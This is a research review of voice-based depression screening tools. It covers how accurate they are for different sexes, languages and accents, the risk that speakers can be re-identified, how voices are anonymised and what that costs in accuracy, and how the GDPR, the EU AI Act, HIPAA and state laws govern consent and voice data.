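Two 2026 studies also compared the sexes and reached opposite results. Estevez and colleagues tested their best model on 24 women and 30 men from an extended version of DAIC-WOZ. They measured its errors relative to those of a program that always gives the most common answer, which would score 1. The model did better for men, with a score of 0.40, than for women, with 0.64.

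These scores correspond to about six mistakes among the women and three among the men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Estevez and colleagues warn that the groups were small and unbalanced. They also weighted missed cases and false alarms equally, so their scores can't show whether depressed women were more likely to be missed. They recommend giving missed cases more weight in any tool meant for patients.

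In a Brazilian study, *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026) found better results for women. They trained seven models on messages from 86 people and tested them on 74 others, whom psychiatrists had assessed with a structured interview. Each of the 74 recorded two WhatsApp messages on their own phone, one describing their past week and one counting from 1 to 10.

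When people described their week, the best model for women had a sensitivity of 93 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. For men, both were 75 percent. Unlike Kintsugi's model, this one was worse for men on both measures, so changing the threshold could not have made it as accurate for men as for women. A plausible cause is the shortage of men in the training data. Only 19 of the 86 people were men, and only eight of those men were depressed.

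The gap was much smaller when people counted. Otani and colleagues suggest that men may find it harder to express feelings when they talk about their week, whereas counting isn't emotionally demanding. The evidence for this is weak because each task had only about 36 women and 36 men, and the researchers used the test results to choose the best of seven models separately for each sex and task.

| Study | Women and men tested | Measure | Women | Men |
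|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur and colleagues | about 2,450 and 990 | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Norbury and colleagues, depression | 974 and 515 | AUC | 0.838 | 0.828 |
| Yang and colleagues, best version | 44 and 63 | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Estevez and colleagues | 24 and 30 | Relative error (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Otani and colleagues, past week | 36 and 36 | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 91.9% | 75.0% |
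| Otani and colleagues, counting | 37 and 35 | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 82.7% | 78.3% |

In the two large studies, the models separated depressed people from others almost equally well for both sexes. The studies with a few dozen people found big differences, but in opposite directions. Most likely, voice models can work about equally well for both sexes when there is enough training data, and the gap in missed cases comes largely from using the same threshold for both.

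### Missing results for Kintsugi's later model

Kintsugi's later model might have a smaller gap, because 41 percent of the people in its training data were men. But Abramenko and colleagues don't report its accuracy for men or any other group. They describe the sex, age and ethnicity of their participants in detail and call them representative of relevant US demographics, but a model can be less accurate for some groups even when the sample is representative.

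The documentation of the released model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, warns that biases related to language, accent or demographic representation "may be present", but gives no figures. The warning is of little use to a clinic because it doesn't identify the patients for whom the score is less reliable.

Kintsugi released *dam-dataset*, which contains its model's scores for 7,034 test recordings, along with each speaker's questionnaire answers, age, gender, ethnicity, income and preferred language. Outsiders can use this data to calculate sensitivity and specificity for each group. They can't check the scores, because Kintsugi left out the recordings for privacy reasons. The dataset also has a column named "is_unbiased", which its description doesn't explain.

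The full test group included about 2,180 men and 630 Black people. If roughly four in ten had high PHQ-9 totals, a researcher could use the data to estimate sensitivity to within three or four percentage points for men and about six for Black participants. That would settle whether the large gap between the sexes persists. The company has closed, so an outside researcher will probably have to do this analysis, but it would take an afternoon and wouldn't require a new study.

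### Language and accent

Kintsugi's evidence is weakest for language. Everyone in both of its large studies spoke English, and the notes on the released model restrict it to recordings of "a single voice speaking English". Yet Kintsugi called its software "language-agnostic" in its slides for the FDA.

The design of the later model also makes the claim implausible. Abramenko and colleagues built it on an English-only version of Whisper, and its scores depend partly on the speaker's words. Someone describing a bad week in Spanish would use words the model never learned to interpret. The slides may refer to a different version of the software, but there appears to be no published test of any Kintsugi model in a language other than English.

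Evidence about accents is almost as limited. Kintsugi describes a "broad range of accents" in its data and infers that the model is robust to them, but its notes don't report accuracy for any accent. Norbury and colleagues compared accents and found AUCs for depression of 0.835 for people with UK accents and 0.846 for those with US or other accents. For anxiety, the equalized odds difference was 0.167, so one group had a noticeably higher rate of missed cases or false positives at the shared threshold. Everyone in the study spoke English as a first language, and the researchers say the model needs testing with other speakers before clinics use it.

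Yang and colleagues excluded non-native speakers from their public speaking experiment because accents could distort the voice measurements. This is reasonable in a small experiment, but a clinic can't exclude patients for having an accent, and if accents can distort the measurements, they can also distort a patient's score.

Otani and colleagues' results suggest that voice screening could work in Brazilian Portuguese, but they trained their models on Portuguese speakers, which doesn't test whether a model trained in one language works in another. Some vocal features may transfer better than others. Estevez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cummins and colleagues, who compared depressed speech across languages and found that speaking rate, articulation rate and loudness were most consistently linked to depression. Pitch is less promising, especially for tonal languages such as Mandarin.

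Larsen and colleagues set the scoring scale for Sonde's app using recordings of 19,615 people from hospital sites in India, then applied it to patients in Pittsburgh, 93 percent of whom were White. The eight voice features had very similar ranges in the two groups. For instance, the typical speaking rate was 75 to 125 words a minute in India and 79 to 120 in Pittsburgh.

This similarity suggests that the scale wasn't wildly wrong for Americans, but it doesn't show that a score means the same thing in both countries. All the Pittsburgh patients were in treatment for mental health problems, so their voices should have differed from a healthier population's if the features track mental health well. Perhaps many of the Indian patients were unwell too, or perhaps a difference between the countries cancelled out the effect of illness. Only two of the 104 Pittsburgh patients were Black and two were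 Asian, so the study provides little evidence about how the app works for either group.

A proper test would apply the same model and threshold to speakers of two languages and compare the results with clinical interviews in each. Kintsugi's dataset records preferred language, which allows a more limited check of whether the model is less accurate for people who speak English but prefer another language. A clinic would have to collect its own recordings and diagnoses from patients who don't speak English before it could interpret their scores.

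## Experiments on whether voice recordings can be made anonymous

Making voice tools accurate for more groups of people would take many more recordings, and every recording can be used to identify its speaker, even after the name is deleted from the file. Software can turn any speech recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice, and compare it with embeddings from other recordings. Someone who obtained an unnamed recording collected for depression screening might match it to a podcast or voicemail greeting by the same person.

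### How easily software recognises a speaker

Researchers measure speaker recognition with the equal error rate (EER). Suppose a program compares 100 pairs of recordings by the same person and 100 pairs by different people. It gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. With a low threshold, it might miss one same-speaker pair but wrongly match 20 different-speaker pairs. Raising the threshold might change this to five misses and five false matches. The two error rates are then equal, so the EER is 5 percent. Random guessing gives an EER of 50 percent. A higher EER is better for a patient who wants to stay anonymous.

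*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 4.6 percent for undisguised speech in a competition to conceal speakers' identities. At that rate, a speaker-recognition program misses 4.6 percent of true matches and wrongly matches 4.6 percent of pairs of recordings from different people. The program's usefulness to an attacker depends on how many voices they have to search. At an EER of 5 percent, an employer who compared an unnamed recording with the voices of 20 staff, including the speaker's, would usually find the right person and about one wrong one. A search through 10,000 people would produce about 500 wrong matches.

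Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024), in *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, simulated an attacker who used a large collection of named celebrity interviews to try to identify the speakers in unlabelled recordings. Only five of those speakers were in the collection. The matching program made one wrong match for every 50 right ones when it ran about 160,000 comparisons, and 1.41 wrong matches for every right one when it ran six million. It found roughly two of the five people both times.

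The researchers conclude that the risk appears small in practice. This is reasonable for a stranger searching the internet, but identifying a speaker is much easier for an employer with a staff list or anyone who knows the speaker's age, sex and town. The experiment did not use such information. It may also have overstated the risk to ordinary people, because the recogniser was trained on the same celebrity collection.

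The type of speech also affects how easily a recording can be matched to a person. In a second test, on recordings of Mayo Clinic patients, the attacker had recordings of known people repeating sentences. About two-thirds of matches were right when the unnamed recordings were also of sentences, but almost none were right when patients held a single vowel. Most depression tools need ordinary speech, which is easier to match than a held vowel.

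### Where depression and identity overlap

Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics used to represent*, found that depression affects some of the same voice features that identify a speaker, so removing the speaker's identity could also remove signs of depression. They took speaker embeddings from networks trained only to recognise people, then trained a second network to detect depression from these embeddings.

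The experiments used 219 interviews from the DAIC-WOZ project, 65 of them with depressed people, and Vocal Mind, a Canadian collection of spontaneous speech from 514 people, 111 of them depressed. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

| What the model used | DAIC-WOZ | Vocal Mind |
|---|---|---|
| Standard acoustic features | 56% | 54% |
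| Speaker embeddings | 63% | 57% |
| Both | 66% | 64% |

The embeddings worked better than features researchers had designed to analyse emotion and health. They also identified people very well, with equal error rates between 1.1 and 1.7 percent, though this was an easy test because each person's clips came from the same recording.

An embedding also reveals a speaker's age and sex, which are linked to depression. Dumpala and colleagues therefore trained models on age and sex alone. On Vocal Mind, the best of these had an F1 score of 0.16 for depressed people, compared with 0.34 for the embeddings. But the age-and-sex model was a weak comparison. Its typical error in estimating severity was 8.35 points, whereas giving everyone the average score would have produced an error of about 6.05. Even the model that combined embeddings with acoustic features did no better than the average, with an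 error of 6.28.

Repeated recordings of 65 people are more convincing, because a person's sex doesn't change between recordings and their age barely does. The more someone's depression score had changed, the less alike the embeddings of their two recordings were, and the more mistakes the software made in recognising them. The researchers had few recordings with large changes in depression, and they don't report accounting for the time between recordings, though the passage of time could also make a voice harder to recognise.

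Removing a speaker's identity from a recording may also remove some of the health information, if some of the same features carry both, but the overlap seems to be only partial. In *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023) penalised a depression model during training for keeping information that identified the speaker. Speaker identification accuracy fell by 50 percent, while the F1 score for depression reached 0.73, slightly better than earlier audio-only models. The model was tested on the DAIC-WOZ dataset, where small differences in score mean little. A model that identifies people half as well may also still identify many of them.

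Kintsugi's developers also found that they didn't need a speaker recogniser. When Abramenko and colleagues compared starting points for an early version of their model, two networks built to recognise speakers reached AUCs of 0.63 and 0.64 for depression, while two built to recognise words reached 0.67 and 0.69. The word recognisers were trained on over 100 times as much audio, so the comparison doesn't prove that information about identity is less useful.

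### How software disguises a voice

Voice anonymisation alters a recording so that it sounds like someone else but keeps other information, such as the words. A standard method that Tomashenko and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. A neural network converts the recording into numbers that represent the speech sounds, and therefore the words.
2. A program measures how the pitch rises and falls.
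3. Another network computes a speaker embedding of 512 numbers.
4. The software finds the 200 voices in a separate collection that are least like the speaker's, picks 100 of them at random and averages their embeddings.
5. A speech generator combines the original words and pitch with the new embedding to produce a recording in a voice that belongs to nobody.

*EASY* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports that this method's equal error rate is only slightly higher than that of the original speech. Replacing the embedding probably isn't enough, because the pitch and even the numbers that represent the words still contain traces of the speaker.

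Other methods remove more information from the recording. One multiplies the pitch and loudness of each speech sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, which hides personal habits of speaking but also distorts features that depression tools measure. The most drastic method transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the text. In the competition, this raised the EER to about 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but lost much of the speaker's emotion. *DiffAnon* (2026) describes the same trade-off across all the VoicePrivacy competitions.

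A high EER shows only that a particular attacker failed. In the VoicePrivacy competitions of 2022 and 2024, the organisers assumed that attackers had a copy of the anonymisation software and could train their recogniser on its output. In 2025, they invited teams to build better attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of these lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points. The strongest anonymisation systems still had EERs above 25 percent, but the organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection. At an EER of 25 percent, an attacker could typically narrow a list of 20 people to five or six, with a 75 percent chance that the right person was among them.

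Patients and doctors can't judge by ear how well anonymization protects a recording. Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, found that 91 percent of the time, listeners could tell which recordings software had altered. But the alteration was most obvious for the speech disorder with the weakest measured protection.

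### What a disguise costs in accuracy

The most direct test of anonymised recordings for detecting depression is in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They disguised recordings in five ways, trained a new classifier on each version and tested it on people who were not in its training data. The table gives their results for Italian speakers, 116 of whom answered questions about daily life and 112 of whom read a fable. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

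| Method | Interview: accuracy | Interview: EER | Reading: accuracy | Reading: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 85.3% | not given | 69.9% | not given |
| Pitch shifted by three semitones | 85.2% | 31.9% | 64.0% | 33.0% |
| Vocal resonances stretched | 82.5% | 17.7% | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Vocal resonances moved individually | 80.0% | 36.2% | 67.5% | 35.3% |
| Voice replaced by a neural network | 77.4% | 48.3% | 72.4% | 43–51% |
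| Words transcribed and read by a synthetic voice | 89.6% | 43.1% | 51.6% | 46.0% |

For interviews, replacing the voice protected people best but reduced accuracy by eight points, while stretching the resonances protected them worst and reduced accuracy by about three points. The reading results don't follow this pattern, and accuracy appears to rise after two of the disguises. With so few people, most of these differences could be due to chance. Only two of the losses were statistically significant, one only barely (p = 0.047). The clear exception is the synthetic voice, which reduced accuracy on the reading task almost to the level of guessing. In a Chinese dataset of only 52 people, none of the five methods significantly reduced accuracy.

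The EERs in the table probably overstate how well the methods hide a speaker's identity, because they come from a standard recogniser that had never trained on disguised speech. Cui and colleagues also built an AI agent that chooses a method for each dataset, and tested its output against an attacker that had trained on disguised speech. The average EER across 14 medical tasks was 33.8 percent. This attacker was still weaker than it could have been, because it had trained on English audiobooks disguised with the synthetic voice, but the patients spoke five languages and the agent used several methods.

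The agent met the researchers' targets on all 14 tasks, while the best single method met them on eight. But the targets were modest, requiring only an EER of at least 20 percent and a loss of less than three points of accuracy. The agent could also keep trying methods until its measurements met the targets. The researchers then judged its success by the same measurements, so some of its passes on small datasets will be due to luck.

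In an earlier experiment, *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to detect suicide risk in 1,223 Chinese adolescents. Accuracy was 70.2 percent with the original recordings, 68.0 percent with the best disguise, which had an EER of 51 percent, and 65.8 percent with a synthetic voice reading the transcript. Averaging the predictions from the disguised and synthetic versions brought accuracy back to 69.2 percent, plausibly because the disguise keeps the melody of speech and the synthetic voice keeps the words. However, the test group had only about 120 people, so a two-point difference amounts to two or three of them.

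A loss of a few percentage points in accuracy would matter in a clinic. At the US depression rate of 8.6 percent, a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 71 percent would miss 25 people with depression in every 1,000 screened, and about 19 percent of the people it flagged would have depression. If the tool lost five points on each measure, it would miss 29 people, and only about 15 percent of those it flagged would have depression.

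The loss of accuracy could be much larger for a tool already in use, because it has never been trained on disguised voices. *Less Stress, More Privacy* (2025), a study of stress detection for air traffic controllers, found that average accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 percent when models were trained on disguised speech. In a test designed for cases where the anonymisation method may be unknown, one model's accuracy fell from 94.4 to 75.7 percent. A clinic therefore can't rely on an existing depression tool's published accuracy after adding a voice disguiser.

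### The words remain without a transcript

Software can detect depression from what people say without producing a transcript, although companies sometimes cite the lack of a transcript to reassure patients. In the Italian experiments, the classifier received only audio. When a synthetic voice read out the interview answers, removing the patient's own pitch, pauses and tone, accuracy was at least as high as before. When everyone had read the same fable, so that the words revealed nothing, accuracy fell to about 52 percent.

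Kintsugi's experiment with cloned voices pointed to the same conclusion, and the company's developers had trained part of their sound model to imitate a text model. This matters for privacy as well as accuracy, because a company that deleted the audio but kept the numbers from that part of the model might still have clues to what the patient talked about.

The words can also identify someone whose voice is perfectly disguised. Callers to a Chinese crisis hotline sometimes gave their names, addresses and phone numbers. Cui and colleagues used a language model to find these details so that software could cover them with noise. The model's F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.57 for an older method, so it could still miss some details. A patient could also reveal who they are by describing an unusual job or a recent accident.

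### Analysing speech on the patient's own device

The simplest way to stop a company from misusing a recording is not to send it. A phone or home computer can analyse the speech and delete the audio, as the home system IHearYou does. Model size needn't prevent this, since the two main networks in Kintsugi's released model have about 80 million parameters each, which would take up a few hundred megabytes.

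The company could then learn only what the app sends back. But if that includes the score and the user's account, the company still knows who may be depressed. Someone with access to the phone could find a saved result, and the user would have to trust that a later update won't start uploading the audio. Independent inspectors could check for such uploads by examining the software and its network traffic, whereas outsiders can't easily check that a company has deleted a file from its servers.

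Because Kintsugi's model is public and can run anywhere, an employer could use it on a voicemail or a recorded meeting without the speaker knowing. The result would often be wrong, but someone might still act on it.

### Keeping only features or scores

A company that needs records could keep measurements instead of audio, though how much this protects people depends on which measurements it keeps. Keeping speaker embeddings, which some models use, including Kintsugi's first, would do little to hide the speaker. A few averages, such as speaking rate and pause length, reveal much less, but they could still help narrow down a short list of possible speakers.

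A depression score alone can't identify anyone, but companies and researchers usually store it with other data. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) studies an attacker who uses software to infer four attributes of a speaker and looks for known people with the same combination. The attacker may not need the software if a dataset already lists such attributes. Kintsugi's public dataset lists age, gender, ethnicity, income and preferred language next to each score. Sixty ages, two genders and five ethnic groups alone make 600 combinations, so some of the several thousand people in the dataset probably have a combination that no one else in it shares. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might then find the colleague's questionnaire answers.

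### Training without collecting the recordings

Developers need recordings to train a model as well as to use it. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages these changes and sends out an improved model. Suhas and colleagues applied federated learning to depression in 2022, in a paper cited by *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (2022).

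The company never receives the audio, but the updates each phone sends are computed from it. If an update is based on a single recording and questionnaire, the server may be able to infer something about both. Combining many people's updates before the company sees them would make this harder. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much these updates reveal about people in depression studies, so "your recording never leaves your phone" does not guarantee privacy.

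Federated learning also makes mistakes harder to find, because developers can't listen to the recordings to check whether a microphone failed or two people were talking.

### Sharing recordings with approved researchers

Some research needs the original audio, especially when outsiders want to check a company's results. In a controlled-access collection, researchers apply for the data and agree to conditions that usually forbid them to identify anyone. Approved researchers still have access to everything in the recordings, so the agreement protects patients only if researchers follow it and store the files safely. Wiepert and colleagues simulated this situation, with an attacker who had received the data legitimately.

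Their results suggest that an organisation can make matching harder by releasing one large set of recordings instead of many small ones, and by leaving out details that would let a recipient divide it up again. It can also disguise the voices before release. Cui and colleagues did this before sharing the adolescents' recordings with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where some of the researchers work. Clinical experts who reviewed samples from three such datasets rated their suitability for sharing under an agreement above 4 out of 5. But these ratings measure the experts' confidence, and people are poor judges of how well a disguise works.

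Bridge2AI-Voice, a US research consortium, faces the problem on a larger scale. It aims to build an "ethically sourced, diverse, and publicly available" voice database, according to *The Bridge2AI-voice application* (2025). The consortium's app includes the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 and asks about medical history, smoking and social background, because the answers can help explain why a voice sounds as it does. The same details would help an attacker identify the speaker. The safest way to release such a collection would be to publish only coarse measurements and broad age bands, and to require an application for access to the audio and full health records.

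## Consent and control of voice data in law

In slides for an FDA advisory committee, Kintsugi described software that "runs quietly in the background" of a call and is "invisible to the patient". But Axios had reported in 2022 that hospitals and insurers were using such tools with "patients' explicit permission", and Kintsugi's chief executive said patients had to agree before the software was turned on.

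Both descriptions can be true if a clinic asks first and the software then runs without interrupting the conversation. If nobody asks, whether the analysis is legal depends on the country and on who holds the recording. A European clinic that secretly analysed its patients' voices would break the law. A clinic in the United States might not violate the main federal health privacy law, which lets it use patients' information for treatment without asking each time.

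### Asking before a background analysis

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data about a person's health unless a listed exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals sensitive information gets the same protection, so a company can't avoid the rule by saying it collected only speech and worked out the depression score itself.

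One exception is explicit consent. Another covers diagnosis and treatment by professionals who have a duty of secrecy, so a European clinic may not need consent. It must still tell patients why it is analysing their voices, who will receive the results and how long it will keep them, which rules out screening without their knowledge.

When a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific and informed. The person must also actively show agreement, so staying on the line isn't enough. The notice Highmark's members heard would fail this test because it mentioned only quality and training, not health.

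A valid request for consent would tell the caller, before the software starts, that it will estimate from their voice whether they may be depressed. The caller must be able to refuse and still get the appointment. They must also be able to withdraw consent during the call as easily as they gave it, so the nurse needs a way to switch the software off. Using the recording to train a model is a separate purpose and needs its own request for consent.

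In the New York study of AI note-taking by Lawrence and colleagues, far fewer patients consented after a detailed description than after a brief one. The GDPR requires something closer to the detailed description, so fewer people would probably agree to a request for voice data that complied with it.

The closest thing to a test case is from Hungary, where the data protection authority fined Budapest Bank about €650,000 in February 2022 for analysing customers' emotions in recorded phone calls, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how angry or dissatisfied they seemed, and staff chose whom to call back.

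The bank kept the results for 45 days along with the recordings. It didn't tell customers about the analysis and had no technical way for them to object, although it had concluded in its own assessment that the risk to their rights was high. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that the bank also used the results to rate the work of the staff who took the calls.

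The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so legally. It listed breaches of general duties, such as informing people and letting them object, but none of the stricter rules on health data. A company that screened voices for depression would have to comply with both sets of rules.

### Is depression an emotion?

The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. Software that measures pauses in speech to look for depression isn't identifying anyone, though it still handles health data. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that data can be biometric under the Act even if it doesn't allow anyone to be identified.

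Voice screening therefore comes close to what the AI Act calls emotion recognition: identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. It is less clear whether depression counts as an emotion. The guidelines say that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. But they list detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition, and give it as an example of something employers may not do.

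Outside the workplace, a vendor would gain little by arguing that the emotion rules don't apply because depression is an illness. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also treat software as high-risk if it infers people's health from biometric data and sorts them into categories. One example is a system that analyses how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease. A program that sorts speakers into "Signs of Depression Detected" and "Not Detected" does much the same with voices.

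The same draft classifies a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk emotion recognition, even if only the wearer sees the result. Sonde's journaling app would probably not avoid that classification by calling its score "Mental Fitness".

The EU's emotion rules don't cover tools that analyse only written text, because text isn't biometric data. The rules therefore wouldn't apply to the program that screened South Korean officials from their typed answers, but they might apply to one that asked the same questions aloud and analysed the sound of the answers. This is odd, since typed answers about someone's mood can reveal at least as much.

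### The ban at work

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly, as covering therapeutic uses of medical devices that carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Even then, an employer may use the device only if there is an explicit need and no less intrusive alternative, and may not use the data for anything else.

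Monitoring general wellbeing doesn't qualify for the exception. The guidelines say that a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work "would not be covered by the exception and would remain prohibited". The ban has no exception for consent, so an employee can't make the screening legal by agreeing to it. This is stricter than the approach to most personal data, but it makes sense if employees find it hard to refuse because they fear, as many of the South Korean officials did, that seeking help will count against them at work.

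Some cases are still uncertain. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its own staff if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job. The guidelines don't extend this allowance to wellbeing uses, such as a voice app that keeps an employee's results private. They also say that the ban doesn't cover medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination. This clearly exempts an employee's visit to her own doctor, but it is less clear whether it exempts a company doctor who screens the whole staff at the employer's request.

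The ban doesn't protect customers, so an insurer could still analyse the voices of people who call its helpline, provided it complied with other laws. It would have to make sure the software didn't also assess the insurer's employees on the same calls.

The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could draw these lines differently. A company that misjudges them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

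### Which AI Act rules apply now

An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect in July 2026 and postponed some of the most important rules, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
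| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to inform people was not postponed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an organisation using one of these systems must tell people about it by the time they first encounter it. But according to another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, giving notice doesn't make the use legal. A clinic that announced a voice analysis would still need a legal basis for it under the GDPR.

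A patient in the EU can demand to be told when a tool is analysing her voice, but until December 2027 she can't rely on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include suitable training data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Those rules are the most relevant to accuracy across groups.

### The clinic and the app in American law

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. Because coverage depends on which organisation holds the data, a voice recording protected at a hospital can lack that protection when an app company holds it.

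HIPAA allows clinic staff to use patients' information for treatment, payment and running the organisation without specific permission. A clinic could argue that screening for depression is part of treatment and that its general privacy notice is enough. HIPAA therefore gives clinics a legal way to use something like the invisible tool in Kintsugi's slides.

Some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree to a recording. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of several companies accused Google of illegally listening to their calls through software it supplied to call centres. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in February 2025, partly because Google could allegedly use the calls to improve its own AI. The ruling didn't decide whether Google had broken the law, but it suggests that a vendor's ability to reuse recordings can create legal risk even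 if the vendor never reuses them.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect their clients' "emotions or mental states". This appears to rule out voice screening in a therapy session even if the client agrees. The law doesn't count physicians as therapists, so a family doctor could still use a screening tool that a psychologist could not.

HIPAA doesn't cover most consumer apps because the companies behind them are neither healthcare providers nor working for one. Washington State tried to fill this gap with its My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024. The Act covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, as well as voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data for something the user asked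 for, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. People can sue under the Act, but it doesn't protect them as employees.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects "voiceprints" but doesn't define them. An ordinary recording is probably not a voiceprint. A speaker embedding, which the first Kintsugi model used, looks much more like one because it can identify a speaker, whether or not the company uses it that way. It is harder to say whether the learned features in the later model are voiceprints.

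A customer sued McDonald's, claiming that its drive-through ordering software had analysed features of his voice, such as pitch, without his written permission. McDonald's replied that it hadn't created a voiceprint, but in 2022 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead because the customer's description of the technology made his claim plausible. Plausibility is a low standard, so the ruling left open whether measuring someone's voice for a purpose other than identification breaks the law.

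Companies have paid attention to the Illinois law because people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving harm. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that every scan counted as a separate violation. A company whose app took a voiceprint daily for a year without permission could in theory have owed each user $365,000 for negligent violations. The legislature amended the law in August 2024 so that repeated collection from the same person counts once, which reduces that amount to $1,000.

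### From storage to deletion

The laws also differ in the rights they give people after the recording. The Illinois column applies only if the tool creates a voiceprint, and the other columns simplify some exceptions.

| Stage | GDPR | HIPAA | Washington health data law | Illinois biometric law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recording | Notice, plus explicit consent unless another exception applies | General privacy notice | Consent, unless needed for a requested service | Written notice and signed release |
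| During analysis | Withdraw consent at any time | Ask for limits, which the clinic can usually refuse | Withdraw consent | No separate right |
| Storage | Get a copy of the data | Get a copy of records used in care decisions | Get a copy and a list of recipients | See a public schedule for destruction |
| Model training | Separate legal basis, often new consent | Authorisation for a vendor's own use, unless de-identified | Consent for any new purpose | Consent before passing it to another company |
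| Sale | Valid legal basis, normally explicit consent | Signed authorisation, unless de-identified | Signed authorisation, valid for one year | Banned |
| Deletion | On withdrawal, though medical records may stay | No general right | On request, including copies held by recipients | When the purpose ends, or three years after last contact, if sooner |

HIPAA's weakest point is that it doesn't protect de-identified data. A hospital's contract can allow a vendor to remove identifying details from patients' data and then use or sell the rest without asking the patients. One way to de-identify data under the law is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including "voice prints", but it is debatable whether that term covers an ordinary recording. Software can match unnamed recordings so well that a vendor that deletes the name and keeps the audio shouldn't assume it has done enough. The alternative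 is to have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small.

Deleting a recording also doesn't undo what a model learned from it. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing illegal, so a patient can stop future training but may not be able to challenge a finished model. However, the European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that regulators could order a company to erase a model if its developer used the data illegally from the start. The US Federal Trade Commission has already ordered such deletions in other cases. In 2021, for example, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

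### One recording in three places

Suppose a woman answers "How was your day?" for 30 seconds and the software detects signs of depression.

**In a clinic.** In the EU, her doctor can probably rely on the exception for medical care but has to tell her about the analysis. She can get a copy of the score and, if the clinic kept it, the recording. If the score is part of her medical file, she may be unable to have it erased, even if a later interview finds that she isn't depressed. She can ask the clinic to add that finding, though. In the United States, she may learn of the analysis only by reading her records. The Illinois biometric law wouldn't help her much, because it excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting.

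An EU company running a wellness app would normally need a user's explicit consent to use her voice data, and would have to delete the data if she withdrew that consent. In the United States, her rights depend largely on where she lives. In Seattle, she could demand the names of everyone who received her data and have them delete it. In a state with no comparable law, she would depend mostly on the app's privacy policy.

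A user in Illinois might have a claim under the state's biometric privacy law if the app made a voiceprint, but the company could argue that the law's exclusion for patients applies. Federal judges have accepted that argument from companies whose websites let customers try on glasses virtually. The defence would be awkward for a company that tells regulators its app isn't medical, because it would have to argue that its users are patients.

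If an employer's programme records an employee's voice, the EU ban probably makes the recording illegal, even if she consented in writing. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers from giving staff medical examinations unrelated to the job, and a test designed to reveal depression is likely to count as one. Voluntary health programmes are an exception, but the employer must keep the results confidential and separate from her personnel file. Her protection therefore depends on whether taking part is truly voluntary. Washington's law wouldn't apply to her as an employee. The Illinois biometric law could, and many lawsuits under it have come from workers whose employers scanned their fingerprints.

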